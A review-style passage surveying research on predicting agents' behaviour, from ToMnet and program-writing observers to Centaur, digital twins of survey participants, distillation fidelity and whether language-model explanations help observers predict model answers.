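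The actors in the main experiment were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to visit a marked square and then collect their preferred object. There were three species: blind actors with memory, actors that saw a 5 × 5 area but had no memory, and actors with both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 actors (three species, four preferred objects and ten random seeds) and was tested on 120 others from new seeds. Each set contained only 30 separately trained networks, because Rabinowitz and colleagues produced the four preferences by relabelling the objects in the input to the same trained network.

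The table gives the average penalty for predicting the next action, where lower is better and equal guessing scores 1.61.

| What the observer used | Familiar actors | New actors |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Current state and current run | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Current state and past runs | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A penalty of 0.73 means that the observer typically gave a probability of 48% to the action the actor took, against 33% for the version with only the current state. The full observer did almost as well on new actors as on familiar ones. When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave it the wrong actor's embedding, the penalty rose to 1.69, worse than giving every action equal probability, so the predictions depended on the individual's past behaviour. However, all the baselines were cut-down versions of ToMnet. A baseline that repeats the last action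 would have been useful, particularly for the blind actors, which keep going until they hit a wall.

To find out what the embeddings contained, Rabinowitz and colleagues limited how much information each could carry. The embeddings then separated the actors by species and preferred object. The sighted actors without memory also fell into two clusters that the experimenters had not known about, depending on whether they explored by keeping a wall on their right or their left. The embeddings held nothing about blind actors' preferred objects, because these actors' behaviour did not reveal them.

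### Actors that miss a change

Psychologists use the Sally–Anne test to study whether children understand false beliefs. Sally leaves an object in one place, someone moves it while she is away, and the child must say where she will look. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version for the grid. When an actor reached the marked square, the four objects sometimes swapped places. An actor with a 5 × 5 view could see a change up to two squares away, while ToMnet always received the whole grid.

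The experimenters moved each actor varying distances past its preferred object, to the marked square. If the actor saw a swap, it became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position. A swap out of its view did not affect its next move. ToMnet predicted this pattern for actors it had not trained on. In a wider range of mazes it was less exact, and predicted that some swaps would affect actors that could not see them.

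The results looked similar when ToMnet's training recordings contained no swaps. This is the study's best evidence that an observer can predict behaviour in situations missing from its recordings, although the actors themselves had trained with swaps. A plausible explanation is that even in runs without swaps, an actor's next move depends on what is near it and what it has already passed. An observer that learned this pattern could predict the response to an unseen swap without representing beliefs as such. Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise attribute the result to watching competent actors with limited views, not to any special feature of the network.

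Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of their observer to predict where each actor believed the objects were. It learned from the actors' reports of their beliefs, which came from an extra output on their networks. An observer of people or of someone else's robot would rarely have such reports, and Rabinowitz and colleagues expect the method will not scale in this form.

Apart from the cross-species test and the unseen swaps, the test situations were of the same kinds as those in the training data. The mazes were new, but the same random procedure placed the walls and objects. The new trained actors came from different random seeds but had the same network design, field of view and reward as the old ones. Doering and colleagues' pedestrian predictor did equally well on familiar and new walkers, but both groups came from one simulator. These tests show that an observer can learn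 a population and place a new member in it, but they give little evidence about how it would handle an actor built by someone else for another purpose.

### When actors arrive one type at a time

An observer can predict poorly even for the types of actor it trained on, if they came in an unhelpful order. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, using 32 actors that each had to pick up a key and go to a door of their preferred colour. Half searched by walking at random, while the rest guessed where the object was, checked there, and guessed again if they were wrong. The observer had to predict the actor's next action and its current intention, which was to find something, go to it or pick it up.

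Nguyen and colleagues compared ToMnet with their own design, Trait-ToM, which uses an actor's past runs to set some of the weights inside the prediction network. In one condition, every training batch mixed all the actors. In two others, the observer trained on one type of actor for 30,000 steps and then never trained on that type again. The table gives the percentage of intentions that each observer predicted correctly.

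| Training order | ToMnet, random searchers | Trait-ToM, random searchers | ToMnet, guessers | Trait-ToM, guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 88.1 | 91.0 | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| Guessers first | 53.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| Random searchers first | 36.6 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 54.6 |

With three possible intentions, random guessing would be right a third of the time, so ToMnet's 36.6% is barely better than chance. Forgetting the earlier types cannot fully explain this, because ToMnet predicted the guessers less well when they came last (46.6%) than when they came first (53.4%). Trait-ToM did better throughout, but it also lost much of its accuracy when the types arrived separately. A household robot would probably meet people similarly, a few at a time and for long periods.

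### New partners in a team

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a varied population by having each observer learn from itself. Each unit in a battle from the video game *StarCraft* learns to infer its own goals and beliefs from its actions. It can check these inferences because it has access to its actual goals and beliefs. It then applies the same inference to its teammates.

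This works only if the teammates are sufficiently like the observer. Wang and colleagues prove that the method selects the right goal from a known list when the mismatch between the teammate's behaviour and the observer's model is less than half the gap between the true goal and the nearest alternative. They also give a sufficient length of recording, which grows roughly with the square of the mismatch. That result requires the teammate's actions to vary enough to distinguish the goals, a form of the persistent excitation that engineers need in order to identify a steering rule.

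To test MetaMind with new partners, Wang and colleagues trained a population of units on each map, then replaced one member of an established team with a unit from that population. After a little further training, teams using MetaMind had a median win rate of 62.7%, averaged across eight maps, compared with 25.9% for teams using MARIE, a rival method that trains its units centrally. MetaMind also led at the 25th percentile, with a win rate of 59.4% against 23.0%.

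The partner was new to the team but had learned on the same map under the same rules. The score was the share of battles won, so the advantage may come from better planning or faster adjustment as well as from better predictions. The test involves a similar kind of novelty to ToMnet's new seeds, but is harder because the partner reacts to the rest of the team.

### Remembering a single actor

An observer can also do without a population. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) built one from *instance-based learning theory*, a psychological account of how people decide from experience. Its memory consists of instances, each made up of a situation, an action and an outcome. An instance is easier to recall if it occurred often or recently. Ignoring random noise, its activation is

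A = ln Σ (age)^(−0.5)

where the sum runs over every time the instance occurred. An instance from one step ago and again from four steps ago has a sum of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while one that occurred only 16 steps ago has a sum of 0.25. The model values each possible action by averaging the remembered outcomes, giving more weight to instances with higher activation.

Nguyen and Gonzalez showed this observer an actor moving through one 11 × 11 grid, then asked it to predict the actor's next move and final object in another grid where the objects had moved. Remembered positions were of limited use there, so the observer first had to infer which object the actor wanted. They used standard memory settings without tuning them to the task. They report that the observer's predictions agreed well with those of people who did the same task, and that it could also predict the behaviour of actors with false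 beliefs.

Unlike Rabinowitz and colleagues, they wanted to model how people predict others, so they judged their model by its agreement with human observers. A model that reproduced people's mistakes would score well on that measure but predict the actor badly. The advantage of their model is that it can start from one actor and a few runs, whereas ToMnet first needs a population of actors.

### Writing a program for the actor

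ROTE, the program-writing method of Jha and colleagues, also models one actor at a time, using 30 candidate programs. Each program's starting weight is the probability that the language model gave to its text. If a program crashes or predicts none of the recorded actions, the language model may make up to two attempts to replace it.

The recorded actions then change the weights. With six possible actions and an error rate ε of 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.1/5 = 0.02. If two programs start with equal weights and only one predicts a recorded action correctly, its weight becomes 45 times the other's. ROTE runs the programs on the current situation and predicts the action with the most weight. Predicting further ahead takes little compute because the programs already exist, whereas a language model asked directly has to generate a new answer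 for every step.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in Construction, a 10 × 10 grid with walls and movable coloured blocks. The actors followed ten hand-written scripts, which ranged from patrolling the border to carrying a green block to a corner. In Partnr, the household simulator, the observer had to predict which of 19 tools, such as "pick" or "place", a language-model agent would use next, but not which object it would use it on.

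The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the best setting or language model for each method.

| Actors and task | ROTE | Language model asked directly | Inference of goals and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts, several actions ahead | 52.2 | 34.0 | 20.2 |
| People, several actions ahead | 32.9 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Language-model agents, next tool | 53.7 | 33.3 | 5.0 |

Choosing the best setting after the test slightly inflates every method's score. When predicting people's actions, the two rival methods did no better than guessing uniformly at random among six actions, which would score 16.7%. ROTE also beat a behaviour-cloning network based on ToMnet's design, as it did in the test on unfamiliar grids.

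Jha and colleagues write that ROTE predicts people's behaviour with human-level accuracy. Ten people played the game, and 25 others watched 20 steps of play and predicted the next five actions. ROTE did about as well as these human predictors, even though the humans had first seen three other runs by the same player. ROTE did better on repetitive tasks such as moving in an L-shape, while the humans did better when the player was moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

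However, the players had been asked to act out the ten scripts (without seeing the code), so their behaviour was unusually easy to describe with a short program. The result is good evidence that ROTE can handle people following a routine imperfectly, but weak evidence that it can predict what people do when they choose their own goals.

### Do compact models extrapolate better?

Jha and colleagues argue that short programs should generalise better than learned networks. They cite Solomonoff's theory of induction, in which shorter programs start with higher probability and the expected total prediction error has a limit set by the length of the shortest program that generates the data. This limit doesn't determine when errors occur, so an observer can still make its first mistake in the first new situation, as it would if it chose "always turn right" for the lamp robot.

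ROTE's success in new grids is the main experimental support, but ROTE and the cloning network differ in more than compactness. The network learned from pictures of actors that followed ten scripts, whereas ROTE received the positions of objects as data and used a language model already trained on a lot of code.

When Jha and colleagues replaced a language model specialised in code with a general one of the same size, ROTE's accuracy on scripted actors fell from 47.9% to 31.2% under the same settings, below the 34.0% that the best language model achieved when asked directly. So ROTE also depends on a training population, made up of programs that people have written. Jha and colleagues also found that shorter programs were associated with higher accuracy, but they compared averages as the number of candidate programs changed. Having more candidates to choose from could have both improved accuracy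 and shortened the programs.

Results with embeddings don't show that compactness itself improves prediction. Two numbers were enough to describe ToMnet's simple goal-seekers, but the same limit gave poor results in training on the reinforcement-learning actors. The later limit on information made the embeddings easier to interpret, but Rabinowitz and colleagues do not report that it improved predictions in unfamiliar environments. Trait-ToM used a description of the actor with more capacity than an embedding, and it outperformed ToMnet. The network also learns this "trait", so the results cannot show that a short, readable trait would do better.

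A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose that people reason about others in something like a specialised programming language, with "knows", "wants" and "thinks" among its basic terms. In such a language, "wants the light" might be as short as "always turn right", though it would take many more lines in Python. For an observer that prefers short programs, the choice of language is therefore already an assumption about the actor. Chandra and colleagues offer their proposal as a theory of human thought, not as a tested predictor.

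ROTE's programs are a poor fit for actors whose actions vary in the same state, whatever language the programs are written in. ROTE calls for programs that always choose the same action in a given state, and it spreads a small probability of error evenly over the other actions. If an actor goes left half the time, up 30% of the time and right 20%, a program that predicts "left" must treat up, right and down as equally likely, however long the recording. ToMnet's embedding handled this kind of actor almost as well as the ideal formula.

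Agents that search for things under uncertainty are also difficult to model. For the household agents, using a strict state machine instead of open-ended code lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 44.0% with the code-specialised language model. With another language model, the state machine scored higher (51.0% against 43.9%), but each figure had a margin of error of about seven points. Jha and colleagues suggest that inferring goals may suit such agents better, although the goal-inference method they tested scored only 5.0%.

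## Predicting people's choices in new tasks

The human players in Jha and colleagues' tests followed scripts. When people choose for themselves, nobody can write down their true controller, and it probably changes as they learn or get tired. The same person may answer the same question differently two weeks later. Researchers can check a reconstructed robot controller against the original, but with people they can only score the predictions. An observer can score well by predicting that people will do what most others do, or that they will repeat their own past choices, as they tend to, so the choice of baseline matters even more than with robots.

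### Centaur

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a single model, Centaur, on data from 160 experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in tasks such as gambling, memory and category learning. They rewrote each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions and every choice.

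Centaur is a modified version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W, the same layer of Centaur computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Training left W fixed and adjusted only L₁ and L₂, two narrow matrices that add 0.15% to the number of weights. Training raised the probability the model gave each human choice, given all the text before it, and did not penalise errors on the rest of the text.

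Binz and colleagues tested four kinds of novelty. The table shows the −log p penalty used in the ToMnet tests, averaged over people's choices, so lower is better. Llama is the original language model, and the cognitive models are psychologists' specialised models for each task.

| What was new | Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | The 10% held back from each training experiment | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
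| Cover story | A known task with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task structure | A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For new participants, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models, and it beat them in all but one experiment. The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could infer a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the text. Using such habits can improve predictions a lot. In a task with two options, a rule based only on the fact that someone repeats their last choice 84% of the time would have the same penalty as Centaur, 0.44.

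The magic-carpet task had the same structure as the spaceship version in the training data, so it tested only whether a new story would make Centaur's predictions worse. Guessing evenly between the task's two options would score 0.69.

Psych-101 included similar tasks with two options and others with more than three, so the three-option task required less extrapolation than it might seem to. The cognitive model for this task was also a weak baseline. Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a two-option task, and its score of 0.98 was only a little better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly among three options. Llama is the more useful comparison, and Centaur clearly beat it.

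Centaur did better than Llama in the new domain, but this does not establish that it did better than guessing. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers, and assigning equal probability to five answers scores 1.61. The experiment may have recorded other responses too, so this score may not be directly comparable with the models' scores.

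All these tests gave Centaur the participant's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also let it run on its own choices, so errors could build up as they do for a cloned controller. In a two-option gambling task, it earned an average reward of 54.12, close to the participants' 52.78. In some runs of the spaceship type of task, it repeated whatever choice had just been rewarded, while in others it planned ahead or mixed the two, a range also seen in people.

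### Whether Centaur uses the task

A model that predicts the next choice well may still have ignored the instructions. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by giving Centaur only the participant's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, tested it without the instructions, with only the choices, and with misleading instructions in place of the originals. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Liu and Ding argue that Centaur learned statistical shortcuts instead of responding to the meaning of the questions.

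Removing the instructions shows how much Centaur depends on them. If its predictions stay accurate, it didn't need the instructions, possibly because the participant's earlier choices already reflect them. For example, an observer who hasn't read the instructions can still infer that someone who picks the higher-scoring slot machine ten times in a row is probably trying to win points.

Misleading instructions are a better test because a person told to pick the worse machine would normally do so, while a model that extends past patterns would keep predicting the better one. The recorded participants never received such instructions, so researchers would need choices from people who did to measure how well Centaur predicts them.

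*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) separates two versions of the criticism. The stronger one, *history sufficiency*, holds that earlier choices already carry all the available information about the next one. In symbols,

Cₜ₊₁ ⊥ {I, S, F} | C₁, …, Cₜ

where C stands for choices, I for instructions, S for what the participant sees and F for feedback. The weaker version, *format sufficiency*, is that Centaur uses the recurring layout of the text to locate the choices but ignores what the statements say. The paper points out that Xie and Zhu and Liu and Ding covered only four experiments each, and that neither pair separated layout from content. One way to do so would be to keep every feedback sentence in place but scramble the numbers in it.

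Results in Binz and colleagues' original article partly answer these criticisms. When Centaur made its own choices in a gambling task, it could find the better-paying option only by using the feedback. Its human-level reward is therefore evidence against history sufficiency in that task, though the article gives no score for choosing at random. The tests with a new cover story and a third option are weaker evidence, because a habit of extending past choices would carry over to both.

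Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it models the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that people did not produce. Binz and colleagues had run a related test, based on a study where participants predicted other players' moves in four economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other players were human and 35% when they were artificial agents with matching statistics. The original participants showed a similar pattern. (Live Science reports the 64% as if it applied across many experiments.) This shows that Centaur is specialised in human behaviour, but it does not answer the objection, which is about what the same method could fit if someone trained it on other data.

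*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the step from matching behaviour to sharing mechanisms. Binz and colleagues offer brain scans as further evidence. Activity inside Centaur predicted the brain activity of 94 people doing the magic-carpet task, or an abstract version of it, better than activity inside Llama did. When five people read sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was very small and not statistically significant in any single layer. A network can contain information that correlates with brain activity without processing it as a brain does, so these results are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step.

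Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a much simpler model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. A language model suggested that participants picked the product with more positive ratings and broke ties by following the best expert. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than this rule did, and saw that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies then fitted the choices as well as Centaur. It scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the original rule, on a measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. Because the simple models were fitted and scored on the same choices, the result shows that a short rule can describe this behaviour, but not that it would predict new behaviour equally well.

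### Few parameters against flexible learners

Economists have tested more directly whether simple models carry over to new settings. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, fit a model to data from one domain and measure its error in another, which they call the *transfer error*. Some domains are harder to predict than others, so they also use two ratios:

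- The *normalised transfer error* divides the transfer error by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new domain itself.
- The *transfer deterioration* divides it by the error of the same model after refitting to the new domain.

Suppose a model's predictions are off by $6 on average in a new domain. If refitting the model would cut its error to $4, and the best method would have an error of $3, the normalised transfer error is 6/3 = 2 and the transfer deterioration is 6/4 = 1.5.

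Their domains were 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Participants saw lotteries with two possible prizes and stated the sure amount of money that they would value equally. Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two flexible "black-box" learners. Expected utility theory used one parameter, for how strongly people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory used up to four, two for the value of gains and losses and two for how people distort probabilities:

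w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, a 10% chance of the larger prize gets a weight of 25%. The black boxes were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar recorded lotteries.

Within a single group, the black boxes did slightly better, with lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

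When Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to one group and tested them on another, their ranking changed. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the normalised transfer error were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, but 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse. For a new pair of groups from the same source, these ranges have at least an 81% chance of containing the error. The gap narrowed when the models were fitted to three groups instead of one.

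A simplified example from the paper suggests why. Suppose the only training record is a lottery that pays $10 or nothing with equal chances, which people value at $3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this exactly. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. For a new lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and otherwise $10, which people value at $11, expected utility theory predicts just under $11 because it assumes that the same attitude to risk applies to every lottery. The tree still predicts $3 because it has no rule connecting the two lotteries.

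The data fit this explanation. Thirty of the groups came from one study that used nearly the same lotteries in 30 countries, and among these the methods had almost identical transfer errors. New people therefore made prediction similarly difficult for both kinds of model, while new lotteries increased the black boxes' errors more. In three groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes. When the models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times when they were trained on other groups. The wall-following robot presented the same problem when its two inputs always varied together. In both cases, an observer can check the training inputs for this problem before making any predictions.

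Thomas and others reported a similar problem in 2024. Neural networks trained on one set of risky choices transferred poorly to another. Centaur is also a flexible learner, but it may transfer better partly because the 160 experiments it was trained on cover a much wider range of tasks.

### Simulating particular people

Psych-101 includes little information about who its participants were. To predict how particular people would respond, Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). They gave each person's full transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The participants and their simulations completed the same surveys, games and experiments, and the participants repeated them two weeks later.

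On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the simulations matched the person's answer 68.85% of the time. Random guessing would be right 27.03% of the time. The participants repeated their earlier answers 81.25% of the time, so Park and colleagues report a *normalised accuracy* of 68.85/81.25, or 0.85. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. A score of 1 would mean predicting people's answers as accurately as they repeated them, so the interviews closed a little under half of the gap between 0.71 and 1.

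Human consistency is a useful reference point, but predictions can exceed it. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, independently on each occasion. Her answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an observer who always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80/0.68 ≈ 1.18. Random noise lowers a person's agreement with herself more than it lowers the accuracy of a good prediction, so a normalised accuracy of 0.85 may be further from the best possible score than it appears.

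Many of the survey questions were also close to what people had discussed in their interviews. According to a later version of the paper, the interviews contain a direct answer to about one in ten of the scored questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Using the interviews this way is legitimate, but finding an answer in a transcript is easier than predicting a choice in an unfamiliar situation.

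The later version reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, and tested whether they captured the individual. For 200 participants, the researchers also asked the model the same questions without telling it anything about the person. Simulations built from basic facts about a person matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the person's actual answers 61% of the time. Simulations built from both interviews and survey answers matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. When asked again, participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

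This advantage disappeared when people played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations had average errors of 0.27 to 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Simulations given interviews or survey answers were no more accurate than those given basic facts. A smaller language model trained on the participants' responses had an error of 0.24, but achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

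Average results can also look good when the simulated effects are the wrong size. In the 2024 version, the simulations and the participants replicated the same four of five social science experiments, and their effect sizes correlated at 0.98. But a high correlation requires only that large effects come out larger than small ones. With the newer model, even the most detailed simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

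### Digital twins and the average person

Researchers and companies often call such simulations *digital twins*. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested them on a wider range of new questions. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. These studies measured 164 outcomes, on topics ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

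They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers across participants, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
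|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 achieved by a model given no information about the person, while random answers score 0.629. Hundreds of personal answers improved accuracy very little over demographic facts, and the difference was not statistically significant. The personal answers did improve the correlation, though it remained weak.

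Peng and colleagues explain how the two measures can diverge. Two people with similar demographics might rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A demographic model might answer 3 for both, while their twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins' answers show who feels less in control. Such twins could help rank people by how likely they are to support a policy, but could still be unreliable for predicting whether a particular person will support it.

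Park and colleagues (2024) reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. As Peng and colleagues point out, Park's team compared answers across questions for each person. If almost everyone scores high on one item and low on another, a model that predicts the average person's answers will do well on that measure without distinguishing between people. The two projects also used different models and information about people, and Peng and colleagues' test questions were less familiar, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Peng and colleagues tried several other language models, including the newer Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1. The twins did worse with Centaur as the base model. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be due to limitations of Llama, the way they formatted the questions, or the difference between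 those questions and Centaur's training data.

Twins did better on experiments that were probably described in the language model's training data. In a well-known experiment on defaults, they strongly favoured the option that was already selected, as people do. They showed no such effect in a new experiment that Peng and colleagues designed on the same principle. Success with a famous experiment is therefore weak evidence that a twin can predict behaviour in a new one.

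*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires, where low average error did not prove that a model had captured the individual. When models predicted people's scores from their writing, many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though a limited one.

Better models may not be enough, because the personal information limits how well answers can be predicted. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning method on everything known about up to 650 participants and their real answers to that question. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The twins had no answers to the new question, yet they matched this method's performance when it was trained on about 180 participants.

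## Predicting a language model from its outputs

A language model, unlike the people in Park and colleagues' surveys, can answer the same prompt a hundred times without remembering earlier attempts, and an observer can change a single word between runs. Running the model is therefore the surest way to learn how it will respond to a new prompt. Predictions are useful when running it is slow or expensive, when the observer has only saved outputs, or when someone wants to understand how the model will respond to a range of inputs.

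### Copies that perform well but disagree

An observer with many of a network's outputs can train a second network to reproduce them. Engineers call this *distillation*, the original network the *teacher* and the copy the *student*. It resembles behavioural cloning, but the recordings are richer because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible answer. In the simplest version, the student's penalty on each input is

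−Σ p(j) log q(j)

where p(j) and q(j) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer *j*. The penalty is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Developers mostly use distillation to get a small network (the student) that takes less compute to run and performs almost as well as a large one (the teacher), so they measure the student's accuracy. An observer who wants to predict the teacher needs to know the student's *fidelity*, which is how closely its answers match the teacher's, including the wrong ones.

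Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured both how accurate a student network was and how often it agreed with the teacher network it was trained to copy. For a small teacher that recognised handwritten digits, a student of the same design, given enough images, gave the teacher's answer on over 99% of new ones. On aSecond task, sorting small photographs into 100 categories, a student of the same design as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of new photographs, even with the largest training set. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree.

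Even 80% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds. If one network is right 75% of the time and another 95%, they must both be right, and so agree, on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore used a more demanding baseline, a student that had learned from a different teacher. Such students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did. Much of the agreement came from the networks being good at the same task, and a copy's accuracy is poor evidence that it will reproduce the original's mistakes.

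The test photographs were in-distribution, so novelty cannot explain the disagreement. More varied training images helped only a little. The main problem was that the students did not match their teachers even on the training images. In one experiment with a smaller network, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, namely the teacher's own weights, but training did not find it. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. With 25% teacher weights, it stayed low. An observer that sees only outputs has no teacher weights to start from. Even if the recordings provably identify a controller, the observer's search may therefore fail to find it.

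Later work supports the distinction between accuracy and fidelity. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between students and teachers was always below 100%, although with small training sets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more accuracy from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models on mathematical reasoning and instruction following. Distillation made the students' responses more like the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the students that most resembled their teachers did not reliably perform best. The study compared the wording and meaning of responses, so it does not show how often a distilled language model would give the same final answer as its teacher.

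### Whether explanations help an observer

Language models can also explain their answers. If an explanation describes how the model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, a property called *simulatability*. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model says that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. An observer would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If the model says they don't, the explanation has misled the observer, even though the original answer was correct.

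Yanda Chen and others introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. They generated new questions whose answers a model's explanation seemed to imply, then checked whether the model gave those answers. It often did not, and explanations that people found convincing were no more reliable. ALMANACS, a benchmark that Mills and others published the same year, compared predictions made with and without explanations. Its test questions differed from the training questions so that an observer could not succeed by memorising typical answers. No type of explanation improved the predictions when averaged over all its topics.

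*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the earlier design by Chen's team. The design measured the accuracy of observers' predictions only when they had seen the model's explanation, so it could not show how much the explanation helped. Some of its questions also depended on knowledge unrelated to the explanation. For example, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. The observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which requires knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

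Newer tests have the observer predict twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

where *x* is the original question, *y* the model's answer, *e* its explanation and *x′* the new question. Any improvement from ŷ₁ to ŷ₂ is due to the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use the same design with both people and language models as observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe their findings as positive.

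Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most questions came from real records. One asked whether a patient had heart disease, given details such as age, type of chest pain and cholesterol. The new question was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, and five language models served as observers. The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

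(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it delivers 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%.

Explanations improved prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The baseline was fair because an observer without the explanation still saw the original answer and could guess that the model would repeat it. Perfect prediction was impossible because the models sometimes changed their answers between runs, but this randomness explains only part of the shortfall. For one model, Qwen3-32B, explanations achieved 35.6% of the possible improvement, while an observer that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved 77.8%.

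All five observers made the wrong prediction for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Explanations produced only 6% of the possible improvement on such dilemmas, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

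So the negative result from ALMANACS does not hold for recent models answering questions of this type. But the new questions were close to the old ones, and each record had a short list of features that could have mattered. In an ordinary conversation, any word in the prompt could have caused the response.

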